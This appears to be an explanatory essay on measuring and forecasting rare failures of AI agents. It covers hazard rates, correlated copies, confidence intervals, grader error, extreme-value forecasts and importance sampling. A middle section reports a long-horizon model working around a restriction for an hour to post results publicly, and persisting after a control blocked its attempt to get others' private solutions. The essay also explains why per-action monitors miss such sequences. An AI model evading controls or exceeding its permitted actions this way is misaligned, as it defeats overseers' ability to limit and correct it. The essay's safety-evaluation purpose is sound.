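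Ord's constant-rate model predicts that the task length for 80% success is about a third of the length for 50% success. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR measured 15 minutes for 80% and 59 minutes for 50%, or about a quarter. Across models, METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports that the 50% length is four to six times the 80% length, rather than the predicted three. Agents were therefore doing worse on short tasks than a constant rate would suggest. METR also read transcripts of failed runs and found that models had become much better at adapting to their mistakes instead of repeating them, which makes Ord's explanation less plausible for newer models.

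By February 2026, Ord had dropped the assumption of a constant hazard rate. *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* discusses a more flexible curve, the Weibull, whose shape parameter k is 1 for a constant hazard, below 1 for a falling one and above 1 for a rising one. For AI agents, the fitted values of k clustered around 0.6. Ord also warned that the Weibull and METR's curve fit the data about equally well, yet differ by a factor of 20 in the task length at which an agent would succeed 99% of the time. The data therefore don't settle the part of the curve that matters for rare failures.

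A curve may fall only because some tasks are harder than others. Suppose half of all tasks have a constant 5% risk per step and half a constant 0.5%. Among the runs still going, the average risk is 2.75% at the first step but 0.9% by step 51, because most runs of the hard tasks have already failed. The fleet with one bad copy is an extreme case of the same effect. Ord raised this possibility in a 2025 footnote. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* simulated tasks of varying difficulty, each with a constant hazard, and got a fitted k of 0.53, even lower than the values Ord found persuasive.

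That paper uses repeated runs to separate differences between tasks from changes within a task. It finds no model whose results clearly show a falling hazard. The results for the five strongest models in METR's older dataset point to a rising hazard. In the newer dataset, the direction depends on how METR estimated the human working times. A rising hazard could also mean that difficulty for an AI grows faster than human working time. Testing which explanation is right would take experiments on the same task at several lengths.

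Sinha and colleagues controlled the task's length directly. They gave models a dictionary that assigns numbers to common words, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. Qwen3-32B made almost no errors on the first step, but within 15 turns fewer than half of its runs were still free of mistakes. A constant error rate would have to be at least 4.5% per turn to produce that result, and testing only the first step would not have revealed a rate that high.

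Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of earlier turns to find out why accuracy fell. With a fully correct record, non-thinking models of over 200 billion parameters were still nearly perfect at turn 100. Those models became less accurate as the researchers added more false answers to the record, an effect they call self-conditioning. Qwen3 models trained to reason before answering did not show it.

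λₜ applies to an agent that has not yet failed. If every mistake counts as a failure, that agent's record is fully correct, so self-conditioning would produce clusters of failures after the first one without making the first more likely. But an office agent also makes ordinary mistakes that are not unsafe. If misreading emails in the morning makes a wrong payment more likely in the afternoon, λₜ rises before anything unsafe has happened.

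When the models could reason at length within a single turn, GPT-5 added up 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, while Claude Sonnet 4 added up 432. If any error makes the total wrong, 80% accuracy over 2,176 steps corresponds to about one error in 10,000 steps. Errors can still compound as LeCun describes, but with an error rate e that low, the decline only matters after thousands of steps. Adding numbers is much simpler than office work, and these were models from 2025, so the figures are not estimates for a current agent.

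### When no single action is the failure

Some harms come from a sequence of actions that would each pass inspection. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes an internal model built to work unattended for very long periods. During limited, monitored use by OpenAI staff, the model behaved in ways that existing evaluations had not captured, and OpenAI paused access.

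One gap in the evaluations was that they were too short. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they hit a technical barrier, but the new model often kept trying. In one case, OpenAI had told it to post its results only on Slack, the company's internal messaging service. The model also published them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site, but only after spending about an hour getting past a restriction, so a shorter test would have missed the failure.

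The other gap was that many controls focus on single actions, blocking a forbidden one or asking the user to approve a sensitive one. In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem it had been asked to solve, and it kept trying after a control stopped its first attempt. OpenAI concluded that each step can look acceptable even when the whole sequence leads to something nobody would have approved.

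A per-action rate can miss failures that arise only from a sequence of actions. If a grader looks at each of 200 actions separately and finds nothing wrong, p is zero and so is Np, even if the session as a whole did serious harm. Np is still an upper limit on the chance that at least one action is graded unsafe, but not on the chance that a sequence of actions does harm. The fraudulent payment that required two errors was easier to detect, because a grader could have marked either error as unsafe. To count failures of a sequence, the grader has to score the whole session, and N becomes the number of sessions.

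OpenAI found that its models got worse at remembering their instructions over long runs, which is a direct reason to expect λₜ to rise during a session. It trained the model to remember its instructions better and built new evaluations from the incidents. It also added a monitor that reads the whole session and can pause it for the user to check, and gave users a better view of what the model was doing. It then restored limited access.

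The evidence that these changes worked is encouraging. When OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be low severity. OpenAI reports no serious circumvention in the several weeks after access resumed. It does not give the number of sessions in either case, so it is hard to turn these results into a rate or put a numerical limit on the risk.

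### Many copies of one model

Copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. They call the assumption that all the results are independent "certainly wrong", and one of their statistical models includes a correlation between runs of the same system on the same task. According to *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of the sets of repeated runs were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent.

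Shared infrastructure may cause runs to fail together, since a server fault can spoil every run in progress. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* compared runs that METR launched together with runs it launched at different times, and found no clear sign that outcomes agreed more among those launched together. But the comparison would usually have missed a modest effect. Much of the agreement probably comes from the tasks themselves, because every copy of a model fails a task that is far too hard for it.

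When copies of an AI share a cause of failure, failures occur in fewer years but affect many more copies at once. If 1,000 copies each have an independent 1% risk of failing in a given year, about ten fail in a typical year. The pattern changes if the only cause of failure is a new invoice template that every copy would misread, and suppliers have a 1% chance of adopting it in a given year. On average, 99 years in 100 would then have no failures, and all 1,000 copies would fail in the other. The average is still ten failures a year, but a developer with enough staff to correct ten wrong payments a year could be overwhelmed by a thousand in the same week.

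Shared mistakes also weaken the common safeguard of having one copy check another's work. Suppose that each copy has a 0.1% chance of misjudging a payment, and let ρ be the correlation between their errors. The chance that both misjudge the same payment is

$$p^2+\rho\,p(1-p)$$

Suppose a model and its checker each make a mistake on one payment in 1,000. If their errors are independent, the chance that both get the same payment wrong is one in a million. A correlation of only 0.1 between their errors raises that to about one in 10,000, which is 100 times higher. Using a different model as the checker helps only to the extent that it makes mistakes on different payments.

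## How closely can a finite test pin down the rate?

So far, the office agent's true rate has been 0.1% by assumption. Its developer knows only that 2 of 2,000 test cases failed.

### An interval around 2 in 2,000

A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true rates that fit the observed count reasonably well. The standard exact version is the Clopper–Pearson interval. Its upper limit is the rate p_U at which a test would show two or fewer failures only 2.5% of the time:

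$$\sum_{k=0}^{2}\binom{2000}{k}\,p_U^{\,k}\,(1-p_U)^{2000-k}=0.025$$

The lower limit is the rate at which a test would show two or more failures only 2.5% of the time. For the office agent, the interval runs from about 0.012% to 0.36%. Over a year of 73,000 actions, that is roughly 9 to 263 expected failures, or between one every six weeks and five a week.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a guide to the statistics of language model tests, recommends a quicker formula: the average score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For pass-or-fail results, the standard error is the square root of p(1 − p)/n, where p is the observed failure rate and n is the number of trials. With 2 failures in 2,000 trials, the range is −0.04% to 0.24%, but a failure rate can't be negative. The formula assumes that the average follows a bell curve, which is a poor approximation when there are only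 two failures.

Precision depends mainly on how many failures a test finds. In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND study of how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show they are safe, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculate that estimating a failure rate to within 20% takes about 96 failures, from (1.96/0.2)². At a failure rate of 0.1%, the developer would need about 96,000 cases to find that many.

All of these intervals are valid only if the developer drew its cases at random from the use in question. Miller explicitly treats a test's questions as a random sample from a much larger, unseen population. A curated set is not a random sample of any office's work, so at best its interval describes other cases that the same people might have written in the same way. The range of "9 to 263 failures a year" would apply to the customer only if the developer had drawn the cases at random from work like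 the customer's.

### When the test finds no failures

Suppose the developer patches the agent, runs 2,000 fresh cases and finds no failures. The true rate could still be above zero. If it is p, the chance of n clean cases in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the rate that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

This is the "rule of three". For 2,000 clean cases, the limit is 0.15%, or 109 expected failures a year, so the test doesn't even rule out the 0.1% measured before the patch. An agent still failing at that rate would get through all 2,000 cases 13.5% of the time. (The rule puts the whole 5% on one side. The two-sided Clopper–Pearson interval has an upper limit of about 3.7/n when there are no failures.)

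Hanley and Lippman-Hand set out the rule for doctors in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983). In one of their examples, none of 167 patients had a reaction, but the true risk could still be as high as 1.8%. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2002) also discusses this example. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) repeats the rule for surgeons, some of whom were claiming zero mortality for their operations, and recommends it for series of more than 30 patients.

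Keeping the office agent's risk of any unsafe action in a year to 1% requires a rate of about 1.4 unsafe actions in 10 million. By the rule of three, showing a rate that low takes about 22 million failure-free trials, or 298 years of the agent's work. For any agent with a constant rate and independent failures, showing that the risk over some period is at most 1% takes about 300 failure-free periods of that length. A single failure raises the number of trials needed from 22 million to about 34 million.

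An agent that meets the target will often fail this test. If its true rate is exactly 1.4 in 10 million, it has only a 5% chance of completing 22 million clean trials, and an agent ten times safer has a 74% chance. A developer therefore needs an agent much safer than the target to have a good chance of passing.

Adding several of these limits together gives a total that is too pessimistic, as *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out. Suppose a task consists of one email, one file edit and one payment, and the developer has run 2,000 clean tests of each. Adding the three limits of 0.15% gives 0.45% for the whole task, but if the risk were that high, the chance of 6,000 clean tests would be about 1 in 8,000. The 95% limit for the whole task is still about 0.15%.

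An operator may care less about a limit on the rate than about the chance of getting through next year. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculate that chance with Bayesian statistics, which combine test results with a prior belief about the rate. For an observer who starts out knowing nothing, the chance of a further period t without failure, after a failure-free period t₀, is

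$$P(\text{no failure in } t)=\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

After 2,000 clean cases, the office agent has a 50% chance of handling 2,000 more without a failure and a 2.7% chance of handling the year's 73,000 without one. A 99% chance of a year without failures would take about 7.2 million clean cases. That is a third of the number from the rule of three, which is consistent with Littlewood and Strigini's expectation that the two approaches agree to within an order of magnitude.

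However, more than one prior can represent knowing nothing. With another common choice, the chance of a clean year after 2,000 clean cases is 16% instead of 2.7%. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* objects to the rule of three and to "noninformative" priors partly for this reason, and argues that it is "better to be candid than conservative". It recommends putting whatever is already known about the risk into the prior. For a new AI agent, it is hard to find prior knowledge that the developer and a sceptical customer would both accept.

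### Flight software and self-driving cars

The same arithmetic applies to safety-critical software. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system that may have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. A system at that limit would run for 10 billion hours on average before failing, which is about 1.1 million years of testing for one copy, or 114 years for 10,000 copies running together.

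Fixing bugs along the way does not shorten the required testing enough. Butler and Finelli reanalysed an earlier experiment in which one program's failure rate fell from 98% per input after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. Extending the trend, they estimated that the program would need 23 fixes to reach the required rate, and that the last bug alone would take 340,000 years to appear. Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because the bugs that cause the most failures tend to show up first, so each later bug takes longer to find and removing it helps less. They add that a fix can introduce a new fault, so confidence in the repaired program requires another long run without failures.

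Another idea was to have separate teams write three versions of a program and take a majority vote of their outputs. If each version fails on one input in a million, and failures are independent, at least two will fail together on about 3 inputs in a trillion. But Butler and Finelli point out that establishing independence at that level requires observing how often the versions fail together, which takes as long as testing the whole system. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found that the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

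Butler and Finelli concluded that engineers must either accept reliability targets low enough to test or give up on measuring reliability by experiment. Littlewood and Strigini examined evidence other than test results, such as a development method's record. If all ten systems built with a method were satisfactory, and nothing else is known about the method, the expected chance that the next one will fall short is still 1 in 12. Combining different kinds of evidence helps, but in their view not enough to validate the most demanding targets.

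Kalra and Paddock applied similar reasoning to self-driving cars, using human drivers as the benchmark. The years in brackets assume 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour.

| Miles needed to show, with 95% confidence, | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported crashes (190 per 100 million miles) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| a rate no higher than the human one, if no failures occur | 275 million (12.5 years) | 1.6 million (1 month) |
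| the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion (400 years) | 51 million (2.3 years) |
| a rate 20% below the human one, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference | 11 billion (500 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

When *Driving to Safety* was written, Google's fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles autonomously. The paper concludes that test driving alone cannot establish safety for deaths and injuries, and that developers need other methods, such as simulation and pilot studies. It also calls for regulations that change as evidence comes in, because some uncertainty would probably remain when the cars went on sale. By the paper's formula, showing that an office agent's failure rate is 20% lower than a known rate of 0.1% would take about 124,000 cases.

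Testing time is much less of a problem for an office agent than for a car or a flight computer. If a test case takes ten seconds, 1,000 machines can run 22 million cases in two and a half days. Butler and Finelli found the same advantage for systems that receive inputs slowly but can be tested quickly. If each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected testing time is 1.1 million years for a system that receives ten inputs a second, but 1.3 years for one that receives one input a day.

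The developer would still need 22 million suitably varied cases and a way to tell whether each output was safe. Butler and Finelli note that checking an answer often takes longer than producing it. Some newer methods try to forecast rare failures from far fewer samples, but they need extra assumptions.

### Why 2,000 outputs may not be 2,000 trials

Suppose the developer had written only 25 scenarios, the number that iAfrica gives for Gray Swan's reward-hacking test, and run each one 80 times. This also produces 2,000 outputs, but runs of the same scenario tend to turn out alike. Let ρ be the correlation between two runs of one scenario. With m runs of each, the effective sample size, meaning the number of independent cases that would give the same precision, is

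$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

| Correlation between runs of one scenario | Effective sample size of 2,000 outputs |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 2,000 |
| 0.01 | 1,117 |
| 0.1 | 225 |
| 0.5 | 49 |
| 1 | 25 |

At a correlation of 1, each scenario either always passes or always fails, so the last 79 runs of each add no information. If all 2,000 outputs are clean, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 11%, not 0.15%. Even if the agent always failed in 11% of office situations, a random sample of 25 situations would include none of them about 5% of the time.

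Miller's remedy is the clustered standard error, a method from the social sciences. It starts with the ordinary standard error and adds a term for every pair of results from the same cluster, such as two runs of one scenario or two questions about one text:

$$SE_{\text{clustered}}=\sqrt{SE^2+\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_c\sum_i\sum_{j\ne i}(s_{i,c}-\bar s)(s_{j,c}-\bar s)}$$

Here s_{i,c} is the score of result i in cluster c, and s̄ is the overall average. The clustered error grows when results in the same cluster deviate from the average in the same direction. Miller computed this error for Anthropic models on tests of ability. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, it was 3.05 times the ordinary error, so the test was about as precise as 1,030 independent questions. On a set of maths problems translated into several languages, the ratio was 1.88.

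With only two failures, the clustered formula is also unreliable. For the 25 scenarios, it gives a standard error of 0.098% if both failures occurred in one scenario and 0.068% if they occurred in two. With no failures, it gives a standard error of zero, wrongly implying that the rate is known exactly. It is safer to count the scenarios that produced an unsafe output. If one of the 25 did, the exact interval for the share of such scenarios runs from 0.1% to 20%.

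Whether to add runs or scenarios depends on where the variation comes from. Miller splits the variance of the average score into two parts. For n cases with K runs each,

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\mu)=\frac{1}{n}\left(\operatorname{Var}(x)+\frac{E[\sigma^2]}{K}\right)$$

where x is a case's own average score and σ² is the variance between runs of that case. Extra runs reduce only the second part, while extra cases reduce both. In Miller's example, with questions of evenly spread difficulty, a second run of each question cuts the variance by a third, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds.

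Whether repeating cases helps estimate the office agent's 0.1% failure rate depends on how the failures are spread across cases. If they all come from one case in a thousand that always fails, repeats are useless for estimating the rate. If they come from one case in ten that fails on 1% of runs, ρ is only about 0.009, and the first few dozen repeats of a case are nearly as informative as new cases. New cases are always at least as informative as repeats, so repeats make sense mainly when writing a case takes much more work than running it.

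Miller warns against lowering the model's randomness setting to get steadier scores, because this changes the behaviour under test and can increase the variance between questions. Lowering it is particularly risky when measuring rare failures, because a query that fails 1% of the time at the normal setting may never fail at the lowest one.

Later guidance mostly puts these methods into practice. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing test results, implements clustered errors and related methods and does not claim new statistics. It attributes Miller's threefold increase to repeated sampling of the same item, but the figure comes from DROP, where different questions share a passage. The correction works the same way in both cases, but the size of the increase on DROP does not show how much repeated runs of a safety scenario would widen an interval. Miller also recommends publishing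 the number of clusters next to the number of questions, which would help readers of safety scores, many of which are published without any interval.

### When the grader makes mistakes

The intervals so far treat every label as correct. Suppose the agent's true rate is 0.1%, and the grader misses 20% of unsafe outputs and wrongly flags 0.5% of safe ones. The expected reported rate is

$$q=0.8\times0.001+0.005\times0.999\approx0.0058$$

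or 0.58%, nearly six times the true rate. In 2,000 outputs, the grader would flag about 12 on average, of which fewer than two would be unsafe. A perfectly safe agent would score 0.5%, and an agent twice as dangerous as this one would score 0.66%, so the reported rate barely responds to the difference that the customer cares about.

If the developer knows the miss rate m and the false-flag rate f, it can work backwards. Epidemiologists use the same correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, for imperfect medical tests:

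$$p=\frac{q-f}{1-m-f}=\frac{0.0058-0.005}{1-0.2-0.005}\approx0.001$$

This recovers the true 0.1% only because q here is the exact long-run average. In a real test of 2,000 outputs, the number of flags varies by chance. About 28% of such tests would produce nine or fewer flags, which puts the reported rate below f and makes the corrected rate negative. Setting a negative result to zero would not show that the agent is safe.

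The correction also needs a very accurate value of f. If the developer estimates that the grader wrongly flags 0.4% of safe outputs instead of 0.5%, the corrected rate more than doubles, to 0.23%. An estimate of 0.6% makes it negative. Measuring a false-flag rate of 0.5% to within 0.1 percentage points would take about 19,000 safe outputs with reliable labels, by Kalra and Paddock's formula. Checking the original 2,000 outputs by hand would be less work than checking that many.

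The correction fails when m and f add up to 1, because the grader then flags safe and unsafe outputs equally often. It also assumes that the grader's error rates are the same on the new test as when the developer measured them. They may differ if the agent's style changes, or if one unusual scenario triggers the same false flag 80 times.

Having people check every flagged output is usually a better use of their time. For the office agent, reviewers would read about 12 outputs and, if they judged correctly, remove all the false flags. The miss rate is harder to estimate, because the roughly 1,988 unflagged outputs contain only 0.4 unsafe ones on average. The developer can plant known unsafe outputs and count how many the grader catches, but planted examples may be more obvious than real ones. If the miss rate is 20% and the reviewers confirm two unsafe outputs, the interval for the agent's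 rate becomes about 0.015% to 0.45%.

These mistakes matter even more in the 22-million-case test, where a grader with the same error rates would wrongly flag about 109,000 safe outputs. People would have to confirm that each one was safe before the developer could call the test clean. The test would also need about 27 million cases, because the grader would have only an 80% chance of catching each unsafe output.

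## Can rare failures be forecast from a small test?

A pass-or-fail test discards much of the evidence about rare failures, because the office agent will usually pass on a request it fails one time in ten, just as it will on one it fails one time in a billion. If the developer instead measured the chance of failure on each request, it could study how the highest chances rise as more requests are tested.

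The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research nonprofit, stated the general problem in 2024. Take a model M, a distribution D of inputs, and a check C that returns 1 for a bad output. The task is to estimate

$$\Pr_{x\sim D}\left[C(M(x))=1\right]$$

when this probability is too small to measure by running the model on random inputs. Extreme-value forecasting approaches the problem by extrapolating from the riskiest queries in a test to riskier ones outside it. Importance sampling makes failures common on purpose and then corrects for having done so.

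### From the riskiest test queries to riskier ones

Anthropic's *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) extrapolates from a small test. It first estimates each test query's elicitation probability pᵢ, the chance that one sampled output shows the behaviour. Sampling many outputs per query and counting the harmful ones measures this directly, but takes a lot of compute. Because a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, the researchers could also calculate the chance of one fixed harmful sentence without sampling. This understates the risk, because the model could give the same instructions in other words. As another shortcut, they measured the chance of a key word in that sentence, such as an ingredient, given the words before it.

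Next, the researchers keep only the ten highest elicitation probabilities and convert each to a score, ψ = −log(−log p). They fit a straight line to these scores:

$$\log S(\psi)=a\psi+b$$

Here S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima such as record floods, gives a reason to expect a straight line. Under fairly general conditions, the highest of many random draws follows one of three types of distribution. Anthropic assumes the Gumbel type, for which the line is nearly straight at high scores.

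The last step is to extend the line. If Q(n) is the elicitation probability that one query in n exceeds, the line implies

$$-\log Q(n)=c\,n^{-k}$$

with c and k taken from the fit. Each tenfold increase in n multiplies the logarithm of the probability by the same factor. Suppose that one in 100 of the office agent's requests has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁸, and one in 1,000 has one above 10⁻⁴. The exponent has halved, so the forecast is 10⁻² for one request in 10,000 and 10⁻¹ for one in 100,000.

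Anthropic forecasts three quantities from this curve. The figures for the office agent assume 73,000 separate requests in a year.

- Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among n queries, and its forecast is Q(n). For the office agent, it is about 8%.
- Behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 10%, it is one in 100,000.
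- Aggregate risk is the chance that at least one of n queries produces the behaviour when the model answers each once, or 1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ). For the office agent, it is about 34%.

More than 99% of that aggregate risk comes from requests rarer than one in 1,000. If the developer ran 1,000 requests once each, it would almost certainly see no failures, and the rule of three would still allow up to 219 expected failures a year. The forecast of about 0.4 failures a year is far more useful, provided the line stays straight beyond the range tested.

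### How accurate were the forecasts?

Anthropic tested for misuse with 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous substances, ten chemical and nine biological. A variant of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that does not refuse requests wrote the queries. Anthropic measured how likely four models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base versions) were to give harmful information in reply. To test for misaligned actions, Anthropic wrote 100,000 system prompts that gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet different jobs and personalities. The model answered multiple-choice questions in which one option meant seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere.

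The researchers made forecasts from small random subsets, mostly of 100 to 1,000 queries, and compared them with results from much larger subsets, mostly of 10,000 to 90,000. Their baseline was a log-normal method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten. The table gives the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was off by a factor of ten.

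| Forecast | Extreme-value method | Log-normal baseline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Misuse: worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Misuse: behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Misuse: aggregate risk | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Misaligned actions: worst-query risk | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Misaligned actions: behaviour frequency | 1.05 | 4.1 |

An average error of 1.7 corresponds to a factor of about 50. However, 72% of the worst-query forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten, so a minority of very large errors must account for much of the average. Many of these forecasts are for the chance of one exact sentence, which can be so small that even a large relative error hardly matters. According to Anthropic's summary of the work, 86% of forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of ten.

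The direction of the errors matters too, because an underestimate gives false reassurance. The extreme-value method underestimated the worst-query risk for misuse 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline. The baseline's error in forecasting behaviour frequency also rose with more data, from 3.3 with 100 test queries to 4.0 with 1,000, probably because most of the added queries were ordinary and carried little information about the tail.

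The extreme-value method's advantage over the baseline is smaller in some of the cases where a developer would most want a forecast. When no system prompt in the test had made the misaligned answer more likely than not, the average error in the forecast probability was 0.14 for the extreme-value method and 0.18 for the baseline. When the researchers scored system prompts on sets of ten questions instead of single questions, the two methods did about equally well.

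A smaller experiment used repeated sampling, which gives a measure closer to what a developer would want to know. The researchers drew at least 100 outputs per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked each for the key word. The worst-query forecasts were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average, compared with a factor of three when assuming that deployment would contain nothing worse than the riskiest test query.

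Anthropic could check these forecasts only because every "deployment" was small enough to test in full. The largest were about 1,000 times the size of the test. For a test of 1,000 requests, one office agent's year is within that range, but a year for a fleet of 1,000 copies, with 73 million actions, is 73,000 times the size of the test. Anthropic expects the method to extend to billions of queries because the line on a logarithmic plot would only need to be somewhat longer, but the experiments cannot confirm this.

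### Importance sampling

Forecasting from elicitation probabilities requires measuring them, and plain sampling needs tens of thousands of outputs to find a one-in-10,000 failure on a single query. Importance sampling needs fewer. The developer samples k outputs from a proposal model q, a version of the system that fails more often, and weights each harmful output by how much less likely the real model was to produce it:

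$$\hat p=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p_{\text{target}}(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

Here h is 1 for a harmful output and 0 for a safe one. Suppose that the office agent has three possible responses to a certain invoice, and that the developer draws 1,000 samples from an unsafe version of it:

| Response | Real agent | Unsafe version | Weight | Typical count in 1,000 samples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
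| Asks for approval (safe) | 99.99% | 50% | 2 | 500 |
| Pays without approval | 0.009% | 30% | 0.0003 | 300 |
| Pays the wrong account | 0.001% | 20% | 0.00005 | 200 |

The estimate is (300 × 0.0003 + 200 × 0.00005)/1,000, or 0.01%, which is correct. The standard error is about 4% of the estimate. The developer would need about 5.7 million samples from the real agent to get the same precision.

The method can also fail badly without warning. Suppose the real agent has a further 0.04% chance of deleting the invoice, but the unsafe version deletes it only 0.001% of the time. In 99% of tests, none of the 1,000 samples would include a deletion, and the developer would estimate 0.01% when the true rate is 0.05%. In the other 1%, a single deletion would have a weight of 40 and push the estimate above 4%. The estimate is still right on average over many tests, but a developer who runs only one would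 get a figure that is far too low or far too high.

So the choice of proposal model is crucial. Angell and colleagues built theirs by activation steering, which changes a model's internal activity while it writes. They compared this activity on harmful and harmless requests, found the direction that best distinguished the two, and partly removed it, which made refusals less likely. To keep the proposal close to the original model, they blended the steered model's predictions with the original's and switched to the original alone after the first few tokens. They used a tenth of the queries to choose how strong each change should be.

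The resulting estimates matched those from 10,000 plain samples but required 10 to 20 times fewer samples. For the five models and 313 harmful queries described earlier, 500 samples could be enough to estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000. The method also worked on harmless but leading questions, where a failure meant flattering the user or making up facts, and it helped most when failures were rarest.

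However, 10,000 plain samples are a weak check on estimates for the rarest failures. A query with a 1-in-10,000 chance of a harmful output would produce none in 37% of such checks, and Angell and colleagues excluded queries with no harmful outputs from the comparison. They also report probabilities too small to realistically confirm by plain sampling, such as 5 in a trillion for one query to Microsoft's Phi-4.

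In 2024, ARC compared importance sampling with another method in a much simpler setting. Both methods estimated how often small language models, with one, two or four layers, would rank a particular token as the most likely next one when given random inputs. The true probabilities were between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000, and each method could run the model only about 65,000 times. ARC's importance sampling favoured inputs that pushed the model towards the target token, whereas Angell and colleagues kept the input fixed and changed the model.

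The alternative, activation extrapolation, fits a probability distribution to the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs and calculates how often that distribution would produce the target token. Importance sampling was more accurate, and both beat plain sampling. ARC still finds activation extrapolation promising because importance sampling has to find examples of the failure. ARC gives the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a function that scrambles its input. Finding an input that produces a particular hash is practically impossible, but estimating the probability of that hash is easy by treating the output as random.

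### Biasing a model by degrees

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) uses methods from statistical physics to estimate how often TinyStories-8M, a very small model that writes children's stories, produces text that is hard to read. The sampler repeatedly cuts a story at a random point, has the model write a new ending, and accepts or rejects the result with a bias towards text that is harder to read. It increases the bias in stages, and a reweighting step combines all the stages into one estimate for the original model.

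This method reached probabilities several orders of magnitude lower than 4.2 million ordinary samples did, while generating about the same number of tokens. In the far tail, some estimates changed by nearly 100% when the researchers doubled the length of the runs, so they trust only the order of magnitude of those estimates. The method needs only the model's outputs, so outsiders could use it. But it also needs a quantity that changes gradually, such as readability. An agent either deletes the backups or doesn't, so researchers would first have to find a graded measure of how close the agent came to deleting them.

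In the post *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (2026), where a rollout is one sampled run, Pernice and Aranguri extrapolate from a model biased towards unsafe behaviour. They mix the next-token scores of Qwen 3 4B, a small open-weight model, with those of a version that has lost its tendency to refuse. A parameter α sets the mixture, from the unsafe version at α = 0 to the original at α = 1. They found that once the rate of compliance with a harmful request is below 50%, its logarithm falls roughly in a straight line as α rises. For example, if the mixture complies 10% of the time at α = 0.6 and 1% at α = 0.7, extending the line gives 0.001% for the original model.

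The claim of 30 times fewer rollouts applies to finding risky prompts, not to estimating their failure rates accurately. Pernice and Aranguri took harmful prompts that the model never complied with in 100 runs, and tested how well each method could pick out those it complied with at least once in 100,000. Their measure, AUROC, is the chance that a method ranks a random prompt from the riskier group above a random one from the other group. It depends only on the ranking, so a method whose estimates were all ten times too low would get the same score.

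The new method also beat a version of importance sampling that used the fully unsafe model as its proposal. That version lacked the blending and switching that Angell and colleagues had added, so the result does not show that the new method would beat their tuned version.

### What has to hold in deployment

All these methods require deployment queries to resemble the ones the developer measured. Anthropic drew its test and deployment queries from the same pool, so they matched by design. It leaves changes in the mix of queries to later work, and suggests building the test from earlier real use or updating the forecast as new queries arrive during deployment.

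Angell and colleagues did predict risk on unseen queries, but in a forgiving test. They had xAI's Grok-3 write 25 rewordings of each of 309 harmful queries, measured the risk of all 7,725, and put a random 30% in the test set. If F(τ) is the share of test queries with a harm probability of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds τ is

$$1-F(\tau)^n$$

The predictions closely matched the results on the remaining 70%. But each original query had 25 rewordings, so nearly every query had versions on both sides of the split. The deployment set was also only 2.3 times the size of the test set. The calculation used the observed distribution without fitting a tail, so it gave zero probability to any query riskier than the riskiest test query.

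Even when test and deployment queries come from the same source, a small test can miss a rare kind of query. Suppose one invoice in 20,000 is in a format that always makes the office agent pay the wrong amount. A test of 1,000 invoices has a 95% chance of containing none of these, and a line fitted to the other invoices does not reveal them. If all 73,000 of the agent's yearly actions were invoice payments, it would have a 97% chance of meeting at least one such invoice in a year.

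*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) tested Anthropic's method on toxic prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. The method was used to forecast the risk that a model would start its reply with an offensive word. It underestimated the worst-query risk for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, with 250 test prompts and 2,050 deployment prompts drawn from the same set, the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60. Schwarzer and Niekum chose that example to illustrate a large error, but its deployment set was only about eight times the size of the test, compared with 1,000 times in Anthropic's experiments.

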